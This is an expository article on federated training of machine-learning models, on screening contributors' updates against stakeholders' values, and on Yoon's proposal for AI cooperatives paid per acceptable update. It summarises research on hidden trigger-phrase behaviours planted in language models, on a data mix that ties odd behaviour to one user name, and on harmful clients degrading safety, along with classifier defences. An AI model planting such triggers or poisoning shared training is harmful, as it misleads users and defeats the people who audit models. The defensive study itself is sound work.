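# Screening Model Updates Against Several Stakeholders' Values in Collaborative Training

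## How shared training works and where values enter it

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party, or contributor, keeps its records on its own machines, trains a copy of the model there, and sends only the resulting changes to a server. The server combines the changes and sends out the result. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and the standard method with phones in mind, so that photos and typed messages could stay on the device. Today the contributors are often organisations, such as hospitals, banks or government laboratories.

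Organisations that want a better model may still object to some of what it could learn or do. A hospital may be glad to help build a medical model but not one that prices insurance. Screening means checking each contributor's changes against such objections before the changes enter the shared model.

### Parameters, loss and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It multiplies and adds to turn an input, such as a sentence or a scan, into an output, such as the next word or a diagnosis. Training sets the parameters using a measure of error called the loss, which is high when the model's output on an example is far from the desired one and low when it is close. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves each parameter a small step in the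 direction that lowers the loss. If the gradient for one parameter is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the parameter goes down by 0.02.

In a large model, this happens for billions of parameters at once. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) puts one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at about 130 GB. The paper calls this 32-bit precision, but the size matches two bytes per parameter, which is 16-bit. The procedure changes the parameters in whatever way lowers the loss on the data at hand, without reference to what the model is for.

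### One round of federated learning

The server sends the current parameters to the contributors. Each contributor trains on its own data for a while, which changes the parameters slightly, and sends that change back to the server as its update. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the old parameters, and begins the next round. According to *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025), this repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough.

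The standard averaging rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If contributor *k* has *n_k* training examples, all contributors together have *n*, and Δθ_k is the update from contributor *k*, then the new parameters are

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta\theta_k$$

If three contributors have 600, 300 and 100 examples, and their updates to one parameter are +0.02, −0.01 and +0.05, the shared parameter moves by 0.6 × 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = +0.014. It rises even though the second contributor's update would lower it. An update's weight depends only on the amount of data behind it. A large update can make up for a small weight, which is why the third contributor moves the parameter further than the second does, but the formula doesn't account for how strongly a contributor objects.

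If each contributor takes only one step on all its data, its update is the negative of its gradient times the step size, and FedAvg gives the same result as ordinary training on the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues let contributors take many steps between rounds because communication was the main bottleneck. Each update is then the sum of many local steps, and FedAvg is no longer equivalent to training on the pooled data.

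Averaging also depends on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 examples. Averaging two networks that had started from different random parameters produced a bad model, but when both had started from the same random parameters, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending everyone the same model.

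Shared training now runs at large scale. Kotevska and colleagues describe fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) a 7-billion-parameter language model on chemistry tasks jointly across four US Department of Energy supercomputers, using more than 1,700 processors. The model's loss on test data fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds, and it outperformed the models that each facility trained alone. The controls they describe govern who may connect, what may leave a site and where code may run. A participant that objected to what the model was learning would need a different kind of control.

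An outsider can sometimes reconstruct facts about the training data from an update, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the combined update. This protects the data but also hides the individual updates that a checker would want to inspect.

### Why an update is hard to judge

A model update is harder to inspect than a sentence, which a person can read and object to, or a dataset, which a person can sample for records that should not be there. The update is a long list of numbers, and *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that such changes to a model's weights are "not generally interpretable".

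Contributors who fine-tune a language model often exchange a LoRA update, a small set of added parameters that they train in place of the full model. It consists of two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change to a weight matrix. For any invertible matrix G, BG and G⁻¹A have the same product, so infinitely many pairs of matrices describe the same change. A check that compares the raw numbers could therefore pass one pair and fail an equivalent one. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) convert every LoRA update to a standard form and then try to infer what kind of data produced it. The method worked well for image generators fine-tuned on faces, scoring 89.6 at recognising facial attributes, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For language models fine-tuned on emotion categories it scored 61.3, which was the best of the methods compared but is a weak basis for vetoing a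 contribution.

Goel and colleagues got further by training an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. They gave models a hidden favourite topic that appeared only after a secret trigger phrase. Asking the model what it had learned scored 1.2 on a five-point scale, while the adapter scored about 4.8 without the trigger. But training the adapter to answer one question about one base model took 4,660 labelled example updates, and an adapter trained on this task was essentially useless for their other task, summarising news stories that a model had learned. Anyone building a checker this way would have to know in advance what sort of change to look for.

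The effect of an update also depends on the model it is applied to and on the other updates combined with it. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) examined publicly posted LoRA updates for Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta. One of them turned out to be for the earlier Llama 3. When several updates were combined, this one mismatch increased the drop in score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from about 9 percentage points to about 22.

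Their clean updates are more interesting. Aharon and colleagues added four of them together, all made for the right model, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 0.707 to 0.603. Some of the four also did harm on their own, so one can't put the whole drop down to interaction. Yet when the researchers added the same four at half strength, accuracy was 0.705, practically the starting value. Whether those updates were acceptable depended on the rule for combining them, which no inspection of one update would reveal. (These were ready-made updates added up after training. FedAvg takes an average and lets contributors retrain every round, so the sizes won't carry over.)

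Checking each contributor's data separately, on the contributor's own premises, can also miss problems. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on requests for a bird species, each preceded by the user name Michael and answered with an obsolete 19th-century bird name. Afterwards the model answered Michael's unrelated questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. When they mixed in harmless examples, with other user names and bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9%. They attribute the increase to the contrast these examples supplied, which tied the old-fashioned manner to the name Michael. This was not federated learning, since all the examples went into one training set, and averaging model updates may not reproduce the effect. But it does show that an auditor can examine a dataset alone, find almost no effect, and be wrong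 about what the same examples do when combined with other data.

### Principals and their constraints

Objections to an update come from people and organisations, usually called principals, even when software submits the update. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, takes the term from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have other aims or know things the principal does not. He includes among possible principals both the companies and users on whose behalf a system acts and the people it affects. Screening can leave out people in the second group. Someone whose insurance premium depends on the model may have contributed no data and sent no update, and then has no place in the process unless a contributor speaks for them.

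*Towards Value-Constrained Credit Assignment in Fully Delegated AI Cooperatives* (Yoon, 2026) is a short proposal for groups that train a model jointly and share its revenue. It gives three examples of constraints. One member forbids military use of the model, another does not want it to score people for insurance, and a third wants it to treat demographic groups fairly, which here means that it performs about equally well for each group. These constraints limit different things.

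The military constraint is mainly about who may use the model, and an update contains no information about future users. Training that makes a model better at recognising vehicles in satellite photographs helps a traffic planner and a targeting officer equally. No test on the update's numbers could separate these two uses, but a licence or an access control can. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a similar agreement between three US weapons laboratories that average their weights into a shared model. Their memorandum of understanding sets out how they manage data and transfer weights. A principal could replace "no military use" with "no training on weapons data", which a checker might be able to enforce, but that is a different and narrower demand.

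The principal might limit insurance scoring in any of three ways. It might want the model never to learn to predict claims from medical histories, to refuse to make such predictions, or only to be unavailable to insurers. Limiting what the model learns is the most thorough option, but it probably also makes the model least useful, since a hospital wants it to predict who will fall ill. Limiting its behaviour preserves more of that usefulness but is easier to undo, because anyone who holds the weights can train a refusal away.

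Equal performance is a limit on behaviour, with the advantage that it can be expressed as a number. Suppose the model is right 92% of the time for one group and 84% for another, and the principal allows a gap of at most ten points. An update that raises the first group to 95% and leaves the second unchanged breaks the limit, because the gap is now 11 points, even though nobody is worse off. The limit applies to the shared model, so another contributor's update in the same round could narrow the gap again.

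### What a check can look like

To enforce any of this, a program needs a value profile, meaning the principal's values in a form the program can apply. A profile can be a set of written rules, a numerical limit like the ten points above, or a model that has learned people's preferences from their choices. *APPA* (2026), a method for fine-tuning a language model on the preferences of several groups, uses learned models, with a separate preference predictor for each group. Some methods use no profile and instead treat a contributor's own update as evidence of its interests. *CRAFT* (2026), for example, requires the combined update to point at least partly in the same direction as each participant's update.

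Either contributors or a server can run the check. If contributors check their own updates, their data and profile stay private, but everyone else has to trust the results they report. A server can apply one standard to all updates, but it has to see them, and its standard can become outdated. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise harmful updates to a language model. They found it less reliable in later rounds because changes in the shared model had also changed what normal updates looked like.

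A more basic choice is whose profile to screen updates against. Under own-profile screening, which Yoon's formula uses, the system checks each update only against the values of the principal who contributed it. The hospital that rejects insurance scoring can be sure that its own data did not push the model in that direction. It can't be sure that the model was not pushed there by others, because an insurer in the same group that has no such objection can send the update the hospital would have blocked. Under all-profile screening, each update, or the combined one, must satisfy every principal, which protects the hospital and gives every principal a veto. The updates that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible region. Adding a principal can shrink this region but never enlarge it, and in a bad case it contains only the update that leaves the model unchanged.

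Checking updates one at a time can give a different result from checking their combination. If every constraint is linear (for instance, "do not move the parameters against this direction"), an average of passing updates always passes. But a model's behaviour is not linear in its parameters, so four updates that each look acceptable can combine into a bad one.

How to handle an update that fails screening is a separate question. For example, a model might have two parameters, and a principal might require that the second not decrease. A contributor then sends the update (3, −1), which fails because it would lower the second parameter.

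- Rejection discards it, and the model gets (0, 0).
- Down-weighting at one fifth gives (0.6, −0.2), which is smaller and still goes the wrong way.
- Correction, or projection, makes the smallest change that passes, and gives (3, 0).

In general, if the protected direction is *a* and the update *u* goes against it, so that the inner product ⟨a, u⟩ is negative, the corrected update is

$$u' = u - \frac{\langle a, u\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}\,a$$

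Correction saves the most useful material, but unlike rejection, which needs only a yes-or-no decision, it requires someone to have found a direction *a* that represents the value in question. For "no insurance scoring", finding that direction is most of the problem.

### Different data and different values

Contributors' updates often disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with values. A hospital with elderly patients and a children's hospital will pull a model in different directions, though neither objects to anything the other does. This is called statistical heterogeneity, and a large literature tries to deal with it. Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry (2025), in *FedPref*, observe that research has concentrated on differences in data and hardware, and they add a third kind, where contributors share a set of objectives but weigh them differently. For example, one drone operator cares mostly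 about speed and another about saving energy. This is closer to a difference in values, but a weighted objective can still be given up for enough gain on the others, and a principal who rules out military use is not willing to make that trade.

Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*, give the example of contributors training a classifier of attractive faces, where half of them find people with glasses attractive and half find them unattractive. No single model can be right for both halves. They also consider teenagers and elderly people jointly training a model to predict the next word of a text message, where a bigger model could learn both styles, and saboteurs who corrupt their data on purpose. Sattler and colleagues call all of these cases "incongruence", which is reasonable for their purpose of sorting contributors into groups that can train together. In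 their simplest case, with two camps, training settles where the camps' gradients point in exactly opposite directions and cancel out. The server can detect this from the updates alone, but it can't determine the cause, because a clash of tastes, a model that is too small and an act of sabotage may all look the same.

Participants can also send similar updates when their values conflict, and the geometry of the updates doesn't reveal the conflict. For example, two hospitals with similar patients can send almost identical updates round after round, even though one forbids selling the model to insurers and the other relies on the sale.

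## A proposal for AI cooperatives that pay only for acceptable updates

Two hospitals may send nearly identical updates and disagree about selling to insurers, but both will want a share of what the model earns. Yoon's June 2026 proposal, from Hongik University in Seoul, uses one procedure to apply members' values and decide their pay. The members of a cooperative pool data and computing power, train a model together and sell services that run on it. Each member is a principal, and a software agent acts for it during training. The agent removes from its updates whatever the member's values rule out, and the cooperative pays the member according to how much the rest improves the model.

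The paper is a few pages of definitions and argument with no experiments, so nobody knows how well the procedure would train a real model. But the formulas are simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so quickly reveals several problems.

### From a gradient to a payment

At step *t* the shared model has parameters θ^t. Agent *i* computes the gradient of the loss on its member's data. A filter F_i then turns this gradient into an admissible one, using the member's value profile v_i:

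$$\tilde g_i^{\,t} = F_i\big(\nabla L_i(\theta^t),\, v_i\big)$$

The filter may leave the gradient unchanged, change it or return zero. Yoon lists several candidate filters, including checks against written rules, projection onto the set of permitted updates and a classifier trained on people's preferences, but does not choose among them.

The cooperative adds up the filtered gradients and takes a step of size η against the sum:

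$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta \sum_i \tilde g_i^{\,t}$$

FedAvg would take a weighted average here. With a plain sum, twenty members with the same gradient move the model twenty times as far as one member would, so a growing cooperative would have to keep lowering η.

To find out what a member contributed, the cooperative applies that member's filtered update, alone, to a copy of the current model. It then measures how far the loss falls on a shared validation set, which is a set of examples that it keeps out of training:

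$$c_i^{\,t} = L_{\text{val}}(\theta^t) - L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^t - \eta\, \tilde g_i^{\,t}\big)$$

If the filter returns zero, the copy doesn't change and the contribution is zero, so the scheme pays nothing for unacceptable updates.

Scoring of this kind is practical. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, which pays strangers in cryptocurrency for updates to a language model. Its main score is almost the same one-step difference in loss, but it uses randomly chosen training data and applies each update at a reduced size to limit noise. They used it to train a model of 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, scoring five contributors per round. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, then used Gauntlet for a model of 72 billion parameters with at least 70 participants. On average, 24.4 participants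 submitted an update in each round and the system selected 16.9 of them. Gauntlet checks whether an update lowers the loss and whether the contributor did their own work, but it does not check values. The compute needed for c_i is therefore probably not an obstacle for Yoon, but these runs provide no evidence about the filter.

They do contain a warning about the score. Lidin and colleagues found that the same contributor, doing the same thing, could get very different scores in adjacent rounds. Rankings within a round were more dependable, so they turned the rankings into a running rating, much as chess federations do. Yoon instead adds up the raw contributions over an accounting period *H*, with optional weights ω_t:

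$$C_i(H) = \sum_{t \in H} \omega_t\, c_i^{\,t}$$

Adding up many steps should even out some of the noise. But the loss usually falls fastest at the start, so the early steps can dominate the sum. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) left the first of ten rounds out of its scores for this reason. Unless the weights correct for this early advantage, a founding member could earn far more than an equally useful member that joins later.

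Finally, each member receives a share of the revenue:

$$r_i(H) = \frac{C_i(H)^{\alpha}}{\sum_j C_j(H)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \ge 1$$

At α = 1 the shares are proportional to the contributions, and a larger α widens the gaps.

### Writing down a member's values

Yoon treats the value profile v_i as abstract and names two precedents. The first is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which developers write principles in plain language, the model criticises and revises its own answers by those principles, and further training uses an AI's judgements of which answers follow them better. The other is a preference model trained on many comparisons between pairs of answers. Members can read and correct written principles but can't easily see what a preference model has learned, though it can pick up things that nobody thought to write down.

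Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tried something in between. They gave a language model some of a person's past ratings, such as whether certain comments were toxic, and had it write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. On the four large datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the information in the original ratings that improved the second model's predictions. They also predicted ratings better than demographic facts such as age and sex did, except in a survey of political opinions. A member could read such a description and dispute it. But it would omit any objection that the member's past ratings never touched on, so a cooperative would need to ask about those objections directly.

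If the principal is an organisation, someone also has to decide whose values go into the profile. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Grounded Constitutional AI, a method for collecting principles from many stakeholders. It starts from people's reasons for preferring one AI answer to another and their general statements about how AI should behave. The reasons matter because a choice alone is ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a question full of nonsense words, and two polite replies ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer reply because the shorter one sounded dismissive. Without that reason, the choice might be read as a preference for detail.

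A language model rewrites each reason or statement as a general principle. The method then groups similar principles, summarises the most central ones in each group and keeps the groups that score best. Bell and colleagues compared the resulting list of ten principles with a list that an earlier method had inferred from choices alone. Of 51 people surveyed, 41 preferred the new list for their own use. The advantage disappeared when 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, so the first group seem to have preferred the mix of principles, not the individual principles themselves. Bell and colleagues stress that the list is only a candidate. The stakeholders have not seen the final wording and still need to be asked whether they accept it.

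The scoring poses a further difficulty for a cooperative because it favors principles that apply often. A principle drawn from people's reasons scores the number of past choices it predicts correctly, divided by the number it applies to plus nine. A principle that gets three of three right scores 3/12 = 0.25, while one that gets 70 of 100 right scores about 0.64. That makes sense in a search for widely applicable rules, but a hospital's refusal to price insurance would score badly because it rarely applies, even though it is not negotiable. It could still get in through the general statements if enough people made it, but a hospital would be wiser to add it by hand.

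All these profiles evaluate text, but the filter has to evaluate a gradient. One way to do this is to apply the update to a copy of the model, have the copy answer test questions, and use the profile to evaluate the answers. This only evaluates the update as a whole, because a bad answer doesn't show which part of the gradient caused it. An agent that wanted to keep the good part would need another method to find it. The learned classifier that Yoon suggests as an option would evaluate gradients directly, but it would need many examples of gradients already labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, and the proposal doesn't explain where these would come from.

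### Three members and one step

Suppose the filters work perfectly. A model has two parameters and starts at (0, 0). The validation loss is half the squared distance to the point (2, 2), so the loss starts at 4. The step size is 0.5.

Members A, B and C have gradients (−2, −1), (−1, −2) and (0, −1). Training moves against the gradient, so their unfiltered updates would move the model by (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5). A has no objections, but B and C object to any change in the second parameter. B's agent removes that change from B's update and sends (0.5, 0). C's update contains nothing else, so C's agent sends nothing.

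A's update alone takes the model to (1, 0.5), where the loss is ½(1² + 1.5²) = 1.625, so A's contribution is 4 − 1.625 = 2.375. B's filtered update alone takes the model to (0.5, 0), where the loss is 3.125, so B's contribution is 0.875. C's contribution is 0. At α = 1, A receives 73% of the revenue, B receives 27% and C receives nothing.

The model moves to (1.5, 0.5). B and C both wanted the second parameter left alone, and it has moved anyway, because nobody checked A's update against their profiles. Yoon's abstract speaks of screening updates "against each principal's value profile", and a member could easily take this to mean all-profile screening, although the formula uses own-profile screening. The choice between the two has a large effect on the result:

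| Screening | Model after the step | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 2) | 0.125 |
| Own profile | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| All profiles, with correction | (1.5, 0) | 2.125 |
| All profiles, with rejection of whole updates | (0, 0) | 4 |

Correcting the updates against all profiles gives B and C what they asked for but leaves the model noticeably worse by the shared measure. Rejecting the updates protects B and C equally well but stops the training, because all three original updates change the second parameter.

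The outcome gets worse for B and C over further steps. Computing those steps requires full loss functions, so let A's loss be half the squared distance to (2, 1) and B's half the squared distance to (1, 2), which produces the gradients above at the starting point. If B keeps filtering and C keeps withholding, the model settles at (1.5, 1), which is halfway between A's and B's targets in the first parameter and exactly at A's target in the second. Because B and C abstained on the second parameter, which they cared about most, A alone determined its final value. Yoon expects training to stabilise in a "value-constrained feasible region" or at a compromise. Here it stabilises at a point that B and C would both reject.

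### What strict values cost a member

If B had ignored its objection and sent its whole update, it would have contributed 2.375, the same as A. With C still withholding, A and B would each have received 50%. Filtering therefore cut B's share from 50% to 27%, and at α = 2 it would cut it to 12%. C could have received 21% by dropping its objection while B kept filtering.

This is partly justified, because Yoon wants to pay for actual contribution and B's filtered update contributes less by the shared measure. B also benefits from its filter, which reduces the movement it objects to from 1.5 to 0.5. But B alone loses income for this restraint, while A earns full credit for moving the parameter that B and C wanted left alone. If the cooperative also corrected A's update against B's and C's profiles, A's contribution would fall to 1.5 and B's share would rise to 37%.

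B's obvious response is to understate its values, which the cooperative would have a hard time noticing because B's own agent does the filtering. There is some evidence that contributors adapt to such scores. In the first half of the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the loss fell faster than in a conventional run with the standard amount of data per contributor. Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants were processing extra data or tuning their settings to improve the score. People who will tune their settings for money may well misstate their values for it too. Researchers have designed payment rules meant to pay most for truthful updates, but Yoon's formula is not one of them.

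*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues more generally that when AI agents represent people, an unfair allocation among the agents can become an unfair distribution among the people. In this cooperative, the people with the strictest values would lose money.

A's and B's contributions also add up to too much, 3.25, when the combined update lowers the loss by only 2.75. Both members push the first parameter towards the same target, and the second push lowers the loss by less than the first. (For this loss function, the excess is the inner product of the two movements, (1, 0.5) · (0.5, 0) = 0.5.) The cooperative doesn't overspend, because the shares always sum to one, but it can divide the money in the wrong proportions. If A registered under a second name and sent its update twice, its two accounts would together collect 84% instead of 73%. Gauntlet discourages this by assigning each contributor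 its own data and checking that the update helps more on that data than on other data, a check that Yoon's proposal lacks.

A standard remedy for the double counting is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each member adds over every order in which members could join. A adds 2.375 if it comes first and 1.875 if it comes after B, which averages to 2.125. B's average is 0.625, so the two now sum to the correct total of 2.75. B's share falls further, to 23%, so this correction does not resolve its complaint. The exact calculation also takes much more computation as members are added, since twenty members can form more than a million groups. Yoon does not claim to be fairer than Shapley-based methods.

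The proposal also doesn't explain how to handle negative contributions. In this example, one appears at the second step. The model is now at (1.5, 0.5), past B's own target of 1 for the first parameter. B's filtered update pulls that parameter back to 1.25, away from the validation target, so its contribution is −0.156. B has done nothing wrong, and its total over the two steps is still positive. But if a fourth member, D, had sent an update of (−0.5, 0) at the first step, its contribution would have been −1.125. If the cooperative had settled accounts then, with α = 1, D's share would have been −53%, meaning it owed money, and A's would have been 112%. With α = 2, squaring removes the minus sign, so D would have received 16% for damaging the model, more than B's 10%.

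Gauntlet avoids this by subtracting the lowest score from everyone's score before squaring. If the cooperative did the same with these contributions, D would get nothing, but C would get 7% for sending nothing. That would break the rule that blocked updates earn no credit. Counting negative totals as zero would be simpler and would keep the rule.

### Choosing what counts as improvement

The analysis so far takes the validation loss as given, and Yoon leaves open who chooses it. Suppose the cooperative measured success by the distance to (2, 0) instead of (2, 2), so that movement in the second parameter counted as harm. With the same updates, B's share would rise from 27% to 39%. Its incentive would also reverse, because sending the unfiltered update would earn it only 21%. So a cooperative could reward strict values by building them into the measure. A would then have good reason to object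 that the others were using their own values to set its pay.

Pejo offers some evidence from real data of how much the choice of measure matters. He scored contributors in federated training on census records, small photographs and film reviews, using four measures. These were the model's accuracy, whether it gave a particular answer equally often inside and outside a sensitive group, how steady its answers were when random noise disturbed the input, and how well it withstood deliberate attacks. He left out the group measure for the film reviews, which had no suitable labels. He then compared how contributors ranked by accuracy with how they ranked by each of the other measures.

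With 20 contributors, the rank correlations were all below 0.1 in size, so knowing who helped accuracy was almost no help in predicting who helped with the rest. Pejo describes correlations above 0.1 in size as a few exceptions, but they make up 11 of the 16 in the four-contributor settings. These range from −0.39, where those who helped accuracy tended to weaken resistance to attack, to +0.31. The scores varied a lot, so some of this may be noise, and random scores would also produce correlations near zero. Still, a cooperative that paid by accuracy alone could easily underpay the member whose data made the model fairer, and fairness is one of the things a member in Yoon's introduction asks for.

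### Traversal learning and the tracing of contributions

Yoon would run the cooperative on traversal learning instead of FedAvg. Batbaatar, Kim and colleagues, including Yoon, designed this method to avoid the accuracy loss that averaging causes (*Traversal Learning Coordination for Lossless and Efficient Distributed Learning*, 2025). Each member reports how many examples it holds to a central server called the orchestrator, which numbers all the examples in a single list, shuffles the list and cuts it into batches. A batch usually mixes examples from several members. The model passes to those members in turn. Without sharing its raw data, each member runs its own examples through the model and sends back the first layer's outputs and the gradients at the first and last layers. The orchestrator works out the remaining gradients, updates the model and sends it out again.

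With 20 members and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, traversal learning reached 70.97% accuracy, compared with 57.71% for federated learning and 71.15% for training on pooled data. It is more accurate than federated learning because each step closely follows what training on the pooled data would do.

Yoon also claims that traversal learning traces contributions better than FedAvg, because it keeps an explicit gradient path for each agent, while FedAvg often requires reconstructing contributions from updates the server has already combined. That is a fair description of FedAvg with secure aggregation. Without secure aggregation, the server receives each update separately and can score it before averaging, as Gauntlet does with separate submissions.

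The more recent version of the method weakens the claim further. *TL++* (Batbaatar and Yoon, 2026) splits the network in two, with members running the layers below the cut and the orchestrator running the layers above it. The orchestrator stacks the members' intermediate outputs into one batch, computes one loss and runs one backward pass. Each member then gets back its own rows of the result and uses them to compute a gradient for the lower layers. Each member therefore has a separate gradient only for the layers below the cut, since the layers above it get a single gradient for the whole batch. Judging by the layer sizes in the paper, the most accurate configuration has only about 1% of the network's parameters below the cut.

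The orchestrator could separate the rest, because it knows which rows belong to which member and the gradient of a batch is a sum over its examples. But this would take extra computation for each member, and Batbaatar and Yoon don't do it. They measure accuracy (91.41% on CIFAR-10, against 74.56% for FedAvg) and communication, but not any member's contribution. They also assume that a given input has the same right answer in every member's data, which is awkward for a cooperative of people with different values.

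The cut also limits the filter, because an agent that computes gradients for 1% of the parameters can't remove anything from the other 99%. The orchestrator would have to filter the rest, and the member would have to hand over its value profile and trust the result. A deeper cut would return more of the network to the members, but it would reduce accuracy somewhat and require much more communication.

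Traversal learning has one advantage for scoring. All the gradients in a step start from the same model and come from known examples, while a FedAvg update may be the sum of many local steps. FedAvg could get nearly the same advantage by limiting clients to one local step per round, but this would require more communication. The tracing claim is so far supported by argument but not by measurements, and the payment formulas don't depend on it.

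### Bans on military use

A deeper objection is that a filter on gradients may be unable to enforce a ban on military use. An update carries no information about the model's future users, so the agent of the member that forbids military use may find no direction in the gradient to remove. If the agent then lets everything through, the member helps to build a model that the cooperative can sell to an army, and may be falsely reassured because the accounts will record its updates as admissible. If the agent blocks everything, the member earns nothing and the cooperative can still sell an army the model that the others have built.

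The best reply is that people who forbid military use often worry about particular abilities, such as identifying weapons or choosing targets, and that these abilities do leave traces in training. The member could assemble test questions on these abilities and compute the gradient of the loss on those questions. An update that would lower this loss makes the model better at the forbidden tasks, and the agent can remove the part of the update that does so. Unlike a licence, this protection still works if someone steals the weights or ignores the terms.

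I think this reply is right, but how much it helps depends on how much military and civilian skills overlap. If a forbidden task needs knowledge that civilian tasks don't, the agent can remove that knowledge and keep most of the update. If it uses the same skill as a civilian task, the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, so removing the forbidden part leaves almost nothing useful. Even when the agent removes an ability, another member can supply it under own-profile screening.

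Some members will object to certain customers regardless of what the model can do. They would need a contract that governs sales, which would work just as well without any filter on updates. The cooperative knows who its customers are when it divides the revenue, so it could refuse military buyers or let members decline their share of the income from them.

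## Safety filters in the joint fine-tuning of language models

The labelled examples that Yoon's learned classifier would need are easy to get when the value is safety. Researchers have published large collections of harmful requests, some with compliant answers and some with refusals, and several groups have used these to build filters for the federated fine-tuning of real language models. The filters enforce their builders' definition of safety rather than each member's own values, but they give evidence on whether a program can tell an acceptable update from an unacceptable one.

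Tao and colleagues, who built the classifier mentioned earlier, first measured how much harmful clients reduced a model's safety without a filter. Ten clients fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B together. Honest clients held ordinary chatbot conversations from the LMSYS-Chat dataset, and harmful clients held harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails. The researchers then gave the finished model the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard safety test, and used MD-Judge, a language model trained to assess safety, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. When all ten clients were honest, 75.77% of the answers were safe. The share fell to 20.77% when two of the ten were harmful and to 14.81% when three were.

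### How the classifier scores an update

Of the two matrices that make up a LoRA update, B and A, the classifier uses only B, and only in the model's first layer. It takes the change in B since the start of the client's local training, writes the numbers out as one long vector *x*, and divides the vector by its length, so that only its direction counts. The score is

$$s = \sigma(a^{\top}\tilde{x} + c), \qquad \tilde{x} = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

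where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector *a* and the constant *c* come from training on labelled examples. A score of 0.8 or more counts as harmful.

Tao and colleagues got the examples by simulating a federated run in which half the clients were harmful. They kept the updates from the first ten rounds and labelled each one by the kind of client that had produced it. This is a neat way to label updates without anyone having to judge them individually, but it works only for someone who already has a dataset of what they want to forbid.

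### From scores to weights

Each client *i* receives a factor w_i between 0 and 1, and the server multiplies the client's number of examples n_i by it before averaging:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} + \sum_{i} \frac{n_i w_i}{\sum_{j} n_j w_j}\,\Delta\theta_i$$

If every factor is 1, this is FedAvg. Tao and colleagues tried three ways of setting the factor.

The step variant scores the client's LoRA matrices after every local training step. It keeps running counts of harmless verdicts, α, and harmful ones, β, and shrinks the old counts by 5% each round so that recent behaviour matters more. The factor is α/(α + β), so a client with nine harmless verdicts in ten gets about 0.9.

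The client variant scores only the final update of the round, converts the score into a factor along a curve, and averages the factor over all the rounds the client has taken part in. The published curve is lenient. A score of 0 gives a factor of 0.99, a score of 0.4 gives 0.75, and a score of 1, which means the classifier rates harm as certain, still gives 0.13. In a round with two clients that score 0 and one that scores 1, the harmful client's weight falls from a third to about 6%.

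In the shadow variant, each client trains a second LoRA copy that is used only for inspection and never enters the shared model. If the classifier flags a fraction ρ of the copy's training steps, the factor is (1 − ρ)⁷. The factor is 0.48 if one step in ten is flagged and less than 0.01 if five in ten are.

The averaging formula divides by the sum of the factors, so only their relative sizes matter. If a round included only three harmful clients, each with a factor of 0.01, each would get a third of the weight, and the server would merge their updates at full strength. To prevent this, the server skips any round in which the average factor is below 0.2 and keeps the old parameters. When three of ten clients are drawn per round, all three are harmful about once in 120 rounds if three of the ten are harmful, and about once in 12 if five are.

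This has an awkward consequence for other values. If a principal mildly objects to everybody's updates and every factor is 0.5, the result is exactly the FedAvg update, as if nobody had objected. Such down-weighting can shift influence between contributors, but it can't slow training, only stop it altogether when the average falls below the threshold.

### Results with three harmful clients in ten

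In the main experiments, each of the ten clients had 500 samples. The server drew three clients per round for 100 rounds, and each client took ten local steps. The researchers used two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and also tried WildChat, another set of ordinary conversations, as the honest data. They measured general helpfulness with the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, which a language model scores out of ten. The table gives the MD-Judge safety score and then the MT-Bench score. The harmful data is BeaverTails throughout.

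| Method | Llama, LMSYS-Chat | Llama, WildChat | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no harmful clients | 75.77 / 2.72 | 53.85 / 4.17 | 96.15 / 5.14 |
| FedAvg | 14.81 / 3.18 | 7.88 / 3.95 | 44.23 / 5.15 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.58 / 2.96 | 4.42 / 4.30 | 59.04 / 5.16 |
| Step variant | 76.35 / 3.07 | 52.50 / 3.02 | 58.46 / 5.04 |
| Client variant | 65.96 / 3.05 | 54.81 / 3.95 | 56.73 / 5.14 |
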